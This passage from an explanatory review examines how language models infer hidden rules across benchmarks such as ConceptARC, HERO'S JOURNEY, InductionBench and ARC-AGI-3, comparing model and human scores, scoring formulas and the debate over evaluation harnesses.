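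In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger and colleagues looked for such cases using ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". They asked models, including o3, for the output grid and the rule in words, then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way or was wrong. When the grids were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features more often and captured the intended concept less often than people's did.

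With images, accuracy fell sharply. A good share of the models' rules were still the intended ones, but the models failed to apply them on the grid. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overrate them on text and underrate them on images.

One fair reply is that a rule that fits every example is not a mistake in logic. If two rules fit, the examples don't determine which one the puzzle's author had in mind. A model's description of its rule may also differ from whatever produced the grid, so a shallow explanation can accompany a sound solution, or the reverse. The text adventures in the next section allow a closer comparison between the rules models state and the actions they take. The models that Beger and colleagues tested are also well behind the current ones.

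How much the finding matters for ARC-AGI-2 depends on how often unintended rules happen to work. Suppose a model always succeeds when it finds the intended rule, uses an unintended one on a share s of the puzzles, and gets the right grid from an unintended rule with probability q. Then

score = 1 − s × (1 − q)

For a score of 95.8%, the share of tasks attempted with unintended rules (s) would be 8.4% if those rules gave the right answer half the time, but 42% if they did so nine times in ten. The high score is therefore evidence that the model rarely used unintended rules only if such rules often give wrong answers.

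Testers can make such shortcuts fail by changing the new input. In the made-up puzzle, they can swap the colours so that the bar is 4 and the single cell is 8. The intended answer is still the bar, but the higher-number rule now keeps the single cell. The ARChitects' colour swaps do something similar during training, since a rule about the digits stops working when the digits change places. Other shortcuts, such as "erase any single cell", still give the right answer after the swap. Exposing that one would take a different input, such as one with a bar of three cells and another of two.

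## Text adventures whose hidden rule must be inferred from past episodes

In HERO'S JOURNEY, the text-adventure benchmark that Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026, the agent has to infer a rule and then act on it, while a grid puzzle ends once the solver submits a grid. The agent must use the right weapon or ritual to defeat a guardian that blocks the way. The prompt doesn't include the answer, but it contains accounts of earlier quests, each with the guardian's class and role and every action the hero took. The agent has to work out from these what a new guardian requires. It works from this fixed set of accounts, whereas in the games in the next two sections it has to gather its own evidence.

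The basic quest has four actions: go to the shop, buy a weapon, go to the guardian and defeat it. Each prompt also includes four accounts with arbitrary outcomes, so the agent has to work out which accounts follow a pattern.

### Four kinds of rule

The benchmark has eight tasks. In four, the hidden rule determines the weapon, and in the other four it determines extra steps, such as performing a ritual or drinking a potion. Both groups use the same four forms of rule.

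| Form | Which weapon | Which extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Class and role each contribute a number, and the sum is the weapon's size | Class and role each contribute a number, and the sum is how many rituals to perform before buying the weapon |
| Compositional | Class sets the size and role sets the colour | Class sets the action (ritual or potion) and role sets whether it comes before or after buying |
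| Conditional | Class decides whether role sets the size or the colour | Class decides whether role sets the action or its timing |
| Override | Class sets the size, but one role always requires a "great" weapon | Class sets the action and timing, but one role always requires a potion after buying |

The conditional form is the least intuitive. A ranger's weapon is always crimson and the role sets its size, so a ranger who is a berserker needs a short crimson weapon. A captain's weapon is always long and the role sets its colour, so a captain who is a berserker needs a long crimson one.

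### Accounts that settle the rule

The compositional weapon task has three classes and three roles, which makes nine kinds of guardian. Suppose the accounts cover six of them:

| | Prophet | Berserker | Chirurgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | colossal crimson | ? | colossal purple |
| Merchant | long crimson | long grey | ? |
| Captain | ? | standard grey | standard purple |

The new guardian is a ranger and a berserker. In the two ranger accounts, the role and colour change but the size stays the same. In the two prophet accounts, the class and size change but the colour stays the same. Rangers required colossal weapons and berserkers required grey ones, so the answer is a colossal grey weapon. None of the accounts contains such a weapon, so the agent cannot copy the answer from them.

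Three accounts could also cover every class and role: ranger and prophet (colossal crimson), merchant and berserker (long grey), captain and chirurgeon (standard purple). But at least four rules fit these three accounts, and each gives a different weapon for the new guardian.

| Rule | Weapon for the ranger and berserker |
|---|---|
| Class sets size, role sets colour | colossal grey |
| Role sets size, class sets colour | long crimson |
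| Class sets both | colossal crimson |
| Role sets both | long grey |

No two of the three accounts share a class or a role, so there is nothing to compare. Zheng and colleagues exclude such sets by requiring the accounts to link all the classes and roles together. If each class and each role is drawn as a dot, and each account as a line between a class and a role, there must be a path along the lines from any dot to any other. The six accounts above meet this requirement because they form a ring through all six dots, while the three accounts form only three separate pairs.

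The same condition applies to the additive form. If a ranger and prophet requires size 4, a ranger and chirurgeon size 2, and a captain and chirurgeon size 0, then replacing "chirurgeon" with "prophet" adds 2, so a captain and prophet requires size 2. The agent needs only these totals and can't determine the separate contributions of class and role, because adding 1 to every class and subtracting 1 from every role would leave all the totals unchanged.

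For the conditional form, every class must appear with at least two roles, to show whether the size or the colour varies. Every role must also appear in both groups of classes. For the override form, every class must appear with an ordinary role, and the exceptional role must appear with at least two classes. If chirurgeons appeared only as rangers, "chirurgeons always require a great weapon" would be indistinguishable from "rangers always require a great weapon".

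### The two scores

The agent has enough actions for n complete attempts, where n is the number of options that a systematic guesser would have to try. If it succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Efficiency is therefore 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. With five attempts allowed, success on the third gives 0.17, although a worked example in the paper gives 0.42, which does not follow from the formula. The efficient-success score is the share of quests completed multiplied by the average efficiency of the completed quests.

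A score of 0 represents a guesser with the worst possible luck. One that tried the n options in random order, without repeats or slips, would average

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (n − 1)

This comes to 0.42 for three options and 0.23 for nine, so a low score above zero is not evidence of any induction.

For the other score, the model reads the accounts and describes the rule in words. A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, marks the description from 0 to 2, and the researchers rescale this mark to between 0 and 1. On 99 sample descriptions, Qwen3.5-27B's marks agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

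### Results by task

The table shows the two best of the six models. The random-guesser column comes from the formula above.

| Task | Random guesser | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini | People | Rule stated, GPT-OSS-120B | Rule stated, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, additive | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Weapon, compositional | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
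| Weapon, conditional | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Weapon, override | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Steps, additive | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Steps, compositional | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Steps, conditional | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Steps, override | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

On average, people beat the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 13 percentage points on efficient success and by 30 on stating the rule. The lead in efficient success comes entirely from the extra steps, where people averaged 0.60 and the model 0.30. On weapons, the model was slightly ahead, 0.71 to 0.68. The other four models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemini-3.1-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick and Olmo3.1-32B) averaged between 0.18 and 0.32 over the eight tasks, below the random guesser's 0.34.

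The human figures come from only seven participants, two linguists and five crowdworkers, who attempted one version of each task while the models attempted 20. People also lost points by mistyping names or walking to the wrong place, so their scores understate how well they understood the rules.

None of the models was among the strongest of 2026, and the two commercial ones are small, cheap versions. Each model could write at most 512 tokens per turn and had to give its action with a brief reason. The scores therefore don't show how well a reasoning model could do if it had thousands of tokens to compare the accounts.

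Replacing the names with nonsense syllables made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini's scores, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13 higher with the nonsense names on the weapon tasks. Respelling the olympiad problems lowered scores partly because it hid languages that the models knew. The nonsense names hid little useful knowledge, because the designers had chosen rules with no basis in the real world. For example, a large enemy might require a small weapon.

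### Copying, carrying out and coaching

To check whether success depended on the evidence, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 or 2 times the number of relevant accounts needed to determine the rule. On four of the eight tasks, including compositional weapons, efficient success rose until the models had enough accounts to determine the rule, then levelled off. We would expect this pattern from a model that infers the rule. Together with scores above 0.9, it is good evidence that these models had inferred the compositional rule.

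On conditional weapons, however, success peaked when the accounts were incomplete and then declined. The models' success rate followed that of an agent that picks at random among the weapons in the accounts, so the models were probably copying weapons from the accounts. When there are few accounts, they contain few weapons, so a random pick is right fairly often if the correct weapon is among them.

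Acting on the rule added difficulty beyond inferring it. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the weapon or the extra steps in a single reply, its accuracy was 0.10 higher than its efficient success on weapons and 0.27 higher on extra steps. For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy was 0.20 higher on weapons but 0.11 lower on extra steps. This lower score may come from the scoring, which gives partial credit for a second or third attempt at a quest but none for a wrong reply.

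The researchers also tested four prompting methods on GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. IDEA, in which the model writes down a hypothesis and a plan and revises both after each failure, helped most, raising efficient success by 0.10 on average. Hypothesis refinement, in which the model proposes several rules and checks each against the accounts, added 0.06. ACE, which collects reasoning tips from failed quests, added 0.05, and ReAct, in which the model does some reasoning before every action, added nothing.

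Hypothesis refinement raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on compositional weapons from 0.42 to 0.87, so the model could evidently use the accounts when prompted to compare rules. No method reliably helped with extra steps.

### Longer rules and faulty examples

A guardian has only two attributes, and no task has more than a dozen combinations of them. Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, used strings of letters instead, which let them enlarge the space of possible rules at will. One of their simplest rules changes a to b whenever it follows b. Six examples cover every string of one or two letters:

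| Input | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a | b | aa | ab | bb | bb |

This rule has a window of two, because how each letter changes depends on that letter and one neighbour. Earlier work in learning theory had proved that, for certain classes of rule, examples of every string up to the window's length determine the output for strings of any length. The solver has to know the class, though, because "follows b" could refer to the input or to the output so far. Both readings fit all six examples, but the first turns "baa" into "bba" and the second turns it into "bbb". The prompts therefore state the class of rule, the window and the alphabet.

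The main test uses three classes of rule, which depend on earlier input letters, earlier output letters or later output letters. All three belong to the lowest tier of a standard hierarchy of string rules, and difficulty rises with the size of the window, the size of the alphabet and the number of changes a rule makes. Hua and colleagues asked six models for a set of changes that reproduced every example in the prompt. With a window of four, an alphabet of four letters and three changes per rule, five of the models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, failed on every rule. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on one of the ten rules in each of two classes and three of the ten in the third. With a window of two, it had succeeded on 90% of comparable rules in the first class. Window size affected success much more than alphabet size did.

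When the prompt contained four or five times as many different examples as necessary, average success fell almost to zero, but repeating the necessary ones did much less harm. The extra examples do not make the test meaningfully stricter, because a set of changes that stays within the window and reproduces the short strings will also reproduce the longer ones. The models seem to have had trouble sorting through the examples. They all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

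In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) included some wrong examples. A model received ten examples of a cipher, a sum in an unusual base or an operation on a list of numbers, with a warning that some might contain errors. It had to write the rule as a Python function, and a problem counted as solved only if the function gave the right output for all ten new inputs. The table shows the percentage solved when the model wrote its function straight away.

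| Model and task | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, letters shifted along the alphabet | 68 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o, alphabet reversed | 48 | 35 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, operations on lists | 40 | 37 | 32 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3, letters shifted along the alphabet | 50 | 24 | 15 | 11 |

GPT-4o's improvement in the first row is odd. Average accuracy also hides changes in which problems a model solves. In one case, introducing errors into the examples left average accuracy unchanged, but only 70% of the problems had the same outcome as before. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model may solve different problems across two runs on the same clean examples.

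GPT-4o solved only 5% of the problems whose cipher replaced the alphabet with the order of keys on a keyboard (A becomes Q, B becomes W). One letter is enough to work out a shift cipher, but ten words may not contain every letter, so a solver of the keyboard cipher has to recognise the layout to fill in the rest.

For the unusual bases, the wrong examples were ordinary base-10 sums. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o propose functions from random subsets of the examples, some of which would by chance contain no errors. The method then ran each function, kept the best and revised it. With 10% of the examples wrong, the method solved 51% of the base-8 problems, compared with 8% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It solved only 5% in base 7 and 19% in base 9. Wu and colleagues had also found that models did better in base 8 than in base 9 when the prompt stated the base.

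### Correct labels from a different rule

In HERO'S JOURNEY, models sometimes succeeded without being able to state the rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) examined this gap in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using a task that psychologists had already given to people. The learner sees small sets of shapes that differ in size, colour and form, guesses which are "wudsy", and finds out the correct labels after each set. Of the 112 rules, 34 combine features with words such as "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". The other 78 compare a shape with the rest of its set, as in "the only blue object".

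In the last quarter of the shapes, GPT-4 labelled 99% correctly under the simpler rules, where people got 93%, and 74% under the comparative rules, where people got 79%. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each set, and compared the model with a Bayesian program that has a built-in vocabulary of logical terms.

| Learner | Labels correct, simpler rules | Labels correct, comparative rules | Equivalent rule stated, simpler | Equivalent rule stated, comparative |
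|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, stating its rule | 93% | 69% | 44% | 0% |
| Bayesian program | 99% | 88% | 82% | 23% |

GPT-4's final statements never compared one object with another. When the rule was "the only blue object", it proposed small blue rectangles or triangles, which fitted 82% of the labels it had seen. For the simpler rules, its stated rules agreed with 96% of its own labels, so it was probably using something close to what it stated. People may do the same, as their descriptions in the original experiment were generally vaguer than the rules they appeared to follow.

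Loo and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 7B on people's answers, including their mistakes. On new sequences of shapes, its answers explained 85% of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian program's did. A version trained on the correct labels was more accurate, at 93%, but explained only 58% of the variation. The answers of the model trained on people's answers also resembled people's on 20 rules left out of training, which reused parts of the other rules, but not on a rule about the majority colour, which required an idea the training rules lacked. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the training changed Gemma's weights, so the comparison is more informative about how people and models make mistakes than about how well current models learn from a prompt.

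### Whether success can show that a model has a rule

A model might label shapes correctly using the wrong rule, just as some models solved grids with unintended rules. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that no finite test, however long, can settle whether a model is using the right rule. They rely on a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work on following rules.

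Kripke defines "quus" as a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, every sum they have done fits both "plus" and "quus". When asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic accepts the arithmetic but asks what in their past use of "plus" made the word refer to addition, so that 125 is correct and 5 is a mistake. For a language model, the training text takes the place of past use, and a benchmark only adds more cases to a finite list.

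Barman and colleagues consider several replies to the sceptic. One is that the person has a disposition to add, but the sceptic can ask what makes it a disposition to follow "plus" and not "quus". Another, from learning theory, is that a learner can assume a general claim is true and drop it after the first counterexample. This only works if the words keep the same meaning as examples accumulate, which the sceptic disputes. Kripke's own answer is that a community corrects its members' usage. Barman and colleagues respond that a model under test faces a fixed record of judgements rather than an ongoing practice. That is less convincing, since users correct models constantly and developers train on the corrections.

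The argument's logic is hard to fault, but it applies equally to people, since no exam has ever excluded every quus-like rule a pupil might be following. It also applies to the tests that Barman and colleagues propose, which are finite too. Those tests can still exclude more rival explanations than a final answer can, because they examine the steps. The researchers ran them on ten open models with up to 70 billion weights and turned off long reasoning in the Qwen3 models.

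The tests of abstraction separate finding a formula from using it. In one word problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to give the general formula, (a − b − c) × d. It then applies its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each, which comes to $3,485. On 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly about equally often (92% and 90%), but the gap was wider when they used their own formulas (87% and 72%).

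When the quantities ran to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score with its own formulas fell to 44%, though the formulas were as good as before. It got 191 formulas right, and applied 181 of these correctly to the ordinary quantities but only 90 to the 13-digit ones. A calculator would remove most of this difficulty, so the drop is only weak evidence that the model lacked the abstraction.

To test recursion, the researchers spelled out column addition as a loop: add the last digits and the carry, put the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, remove the last digits and repeat. The model had to record every step. Qwen3-32B's share of correct sums fell from 90% with 5-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit ones. A constant error rate per digit could explain most of this drop, because a 90% chance of getting 5 digits right implies a 48% chance of getting 35 right. Llama-3.1-70B's share fell from 82%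 to 0%, a much steeper drop than a constant error rate would produce.

The recorded steps cast more doubt on whether the model followed the rule. The paper's main text counts 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums as properly worked, while an appendix reports no correct working, even with lenient scoring. On either count, most of the correct sums did not come from the supplied rule, so correct answers were poor evidence of rule-following. In one typical case, the model added a 0 to the answer at every step and still gave the correct sum.

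Identifiability establishes that the evidence favours one answer within a reasonable set of rules, so a tester can fairly mark other answers wrong. It does not refute Kripke's sceptic, because the six accounts in the weapon table settle the rule only among rules that treat every combination of class and role in the same way. The accounts also fit "class sets size and role sets colour, except that a ranger and berserker requires a short white weapon". Which rule the model followed is a separate question, and only the model's answers or inner workings can provide evidence about it.

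The sceptic's room for doubt depends on the size of the domain. With nine kinds of guardian, testers can check all three that the accounts leave out and find any exception. The letter strings in *InductionBench* have no maximum length, but a few short strings determine the output for all the rest, provided that the rule belongs to the stated class. Addition offers no such guarantee when a model's method is unknown, so testers have to decide which rival rules are worth excluding. Nothing in ordinary training text would make "quus" a likely rival, but base-10 addition is a very likely one when a model should be adding in base 8. A few sums whose last digits add up to eight or more will distinguish base-10 from base-8 addition.

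## Games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3)

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The benchmark consists of 135 small video games. The agent gets no accounts of earlier play and starts without knowing what the controls do, what the shapes on the screen stand for or how to win. The best models scored under 1% at launch. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another.

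### How the games work

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move and select a cell. The grid changes only when the agent moves, so a slow player has no disadvantage. Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels introduce new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones.

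*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of LS20, a public game in which the player carries a symbol that has to match a goal. On level 2, the player must rotate the symbol and reach the goal before running out of energy. Yellow stations restore the energy, but each works only once. An agent that expects to use a station twice will run out of energy and has to work out why. On level 3, the symbol can also change colour. By level 5, the marker that rotates the symbol moves, so the player has to meet it at the right moment.

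The developers had random players make up to a million moves to check that nobody could beat the later levels by luck. They were more lenient with tutorials. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of beating the first level of LS20.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier grid puzzles.

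### Scoring by number of actions

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If people complete a level in h actions and the agent completes it in a, then

level score = (h/a, or 1.15 if that is smaller)²

Suppose people need 20 actions to complete a level and the agent needs 40. The ratio is 0.5, which is squared to give a score of 25%. With 100 actions the agent would score 4%, the lowest score for a completed level, because ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the number of actions people need. An unfinished level scores 0.

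The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. As written, the formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows a level score of up to 132%. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and Zeng and colleagues apply the cap after squaring. The two versions give different scores only on levels where the agent beats the human baseline.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An agent that finishes the first four levels with twice as many actions as people scores

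0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21 = 12%

If it matched people on those four levels, it would score 48%. It could not score higher by being faster, because a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

An agent that completed only the tutorial of each six-level game, at human speed, would score 4.8%. The models scored 0.1% to 0.5% at launch, so they can't have completed many tutorials efficiently.

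Only moves in the game count as actions. Between moves, an agent can reason at length or simulate thousands of possibilities in code without lowering its score. Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by both prior knowledge and experience, whereas this score accounts only for experience within the game, so it cannot measure how much training a model needed to be able to learn quickly.

### The human baseline

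ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without giving them instructions for any of the games. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. People typically tried about nine games, once each. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, though its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

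For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values.

In a forum post, momom2 objects that this metric guarantees people a high score and can't register superhuman performance. The first objection is fair if readers assume that an ordinary person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. Scoring 100% roughly means completing every level as efficiently as the typical person who completes it. The cap does hide how far an agent surpasses people, but ARC Prize can still publish the action counts, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

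### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now tests commercial models with two harnesses. In the standard harness, every model learns from the same short prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, and it can carry forward any notes it writes in its replies. The second, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations (called compaction) so that the model can reuse earlier work.

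The table gives official scores, which ARC Prize bases on the semi-private games. The launch scores come from *ARC-AGI-3*, the July scores from ARC Prize's list of results, and the GPT-6 Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Release, 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
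| March (benchmark launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March (benchmark launch) | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), while Faisal gives 81.2%. Either figure would put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for the same model but doesn't name the harness. The difference is large enough that this score presumably comes from the adapter.

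With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a very large increase for two months. When Astra came out, many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mismatch and says that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

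The annual competition for offline systems is a separate test. Tufa Labs won it in December 2026 with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, who won the competition on the grid puzzles, came second. No one has won the $700,000 grand prize. In June, Tufa Labs had won a mid-year prize with what ARC Prize describes as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

In a preview competition in summer 2025, Tufa Labs had come first with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its system was a small image network that predicted which actions would change the screen, so it mostly searched without understanding the game. The December score looks similar to the standard scores of the best commercial models, but entrants could design their systems for these games, while the official leaderboard is meant to exclude such preparation.

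### What the model remembers between moves

The early scores could have been low because the models reasoned badly or because the harness made them forget. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1%, and found three recurring types of reasoning error. OpenAI then examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed much of the model's confusion to the standard harness.

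OpenAI identified two problems with the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, and had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells and takes at least that many characters, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens. People need an average of 94 actions per level on the public games, and a model that needed as many would often lose its record of a level's opening before finishing the level.

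OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with its reasoning retained and with compaction instead of deletion. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The table shows ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. It lists the model's score on the semi-private games and the average cost per game to the nearest $10.

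| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost per game, standard harness | Cost per game, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $470 | $320 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $680 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $340 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $870 | $350 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $690 | $390 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $910 | $430 |

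With the adapter, reasoning effort made hardly any difference. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort with the standard harness. If "none" means the model produced no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come mainly from better handling of the history. Astra could still have reasoned in its visible replies. The result suggests that keeping a usable record of the game mattered more for this model than preserving its hidden reasoning, though only testing each setting separately could confirm that.

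It is also odd that Astra did worse on the standard harness with low effort than with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this.

More reasoning usually made runs cheaper, probably because a model that figures out a game finishes it in fewer moves instead of continuing until the action limit. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only this minimal interface. It also worries that a harness can contain human insight that then counts towards the model's score. A team at Duke University designed a harness using three of the public games, and ARC Prize tried it on the rest. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%,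 but its score on another game remained at 0%. When OpenAI published its experiment, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI replies that no harness measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them that way in its own products. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for and that most users never encounter.

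OpenAI has the better argument if the question is whether a model can learn new rules from experience. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no information about the games, unlike a harness that someone has tuned to them. The human testers could also remember what they had seen and thought. The standard harness also tests the skill of writing notes that make sense to a reader who has forgotten everything else. That skill is useful, but a model can lack it and still be good at working out rules. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because adapters can differ in quality. ARC Prize has reported both scores since September.

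### Astra's notes and code

ARC Prize examined the notes Astra wrote as it played. Other models also take notes, but Astra's were unusually compact and precise, and it invented a shorthand for each game. In a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the mechanisms. In another game, it recorded the turn, its coordinates, and that it was facing west and carrying nothing.

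These notes separate the state of the game from the rules for changing it, so the model can apply a rule to a new position without searching its history for a similar position. But they don't show how the model computes its moves internally. A written rule may describe only part of what the model is doing, as with the stated rules in the earlier experiments on grids and shapes.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that keeps the complete history of a game and lets the model search it and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and one for predicting patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the screen. People didn't have these tools in the human tests, so ARC Prize treats the results as the performance of the model and tools together.

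With the provider adapter, which gave it no code to run, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even after learning to win. It now finds that the best models tend either to miss a game's mechanics or, once they understand them, to play about as efficiently as people.

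### Writing the rules as a program

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, requires the model to express its understanding of a game as a program that predicts what each action will do:

(predicted next screen, new internal state) = P(internal state, current screen, action)

The internal state holds anything the current screen does not show, such as an object hidden behind another. The model writes the program P itself, including how to divide the screen into objects. It then works in a cycle with four parts:

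- **Hypothesis.** The model writes or revises the program.
- **Certification.** The harness replays the recorded actions through the program and reports any wrong predictions.
- **Planning.** The model chooses a target, and the harness searches inside the program for actions that reach it. The target can also be an experiment, such as a position in which the model can test an uncertain rule.
- **Verified action.** The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the prediction.

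The model's weights stay fixed, so what it learns during a game exists only in its context and its saved files. The search uses no actions, because it runs in the program and not in the game.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. The models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the standard harness. The table compares Schema with the companies' own coding tools, which already let a model keep notes and run code.

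| Model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

Fable 5 completed all 183 levels with 57% of the actions in the human baseline. The September paper's scores are more convincing than those of the first release in July because it reports each model separately. In the July release, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to retry any game on which a model scored below 80%, and counted the higher score.

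The researchers changed or removed one part of Schema at a time to find out which parts matter. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without certification | 62.3% |
| Without planning | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without verified action | 52.4% |

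Verified action mattered most. On level 2 of LS20, for example, a version without it planned 43 moves that relied on refuelling twice at the same station. The station vanished when the player left it on the first move, contradicting the program's prediction. The harness carried out the other 42 moves anyway, and the player ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction had failed in the same plan.

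Certification prevents a model from breaking one rule while fixing another. On level 3 of AR25, a game with mirrors, a version without certification changed how its program identified the selected piece. The old program had correctly predicted all 16 recorded moves from level 1, but the revised one predicted only one of them. Planning helped even when the rules were correct. A version without planning reached level 5 of LS20 with a program that matched all 252 recorded moves it was checked against, but it took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the complete system.

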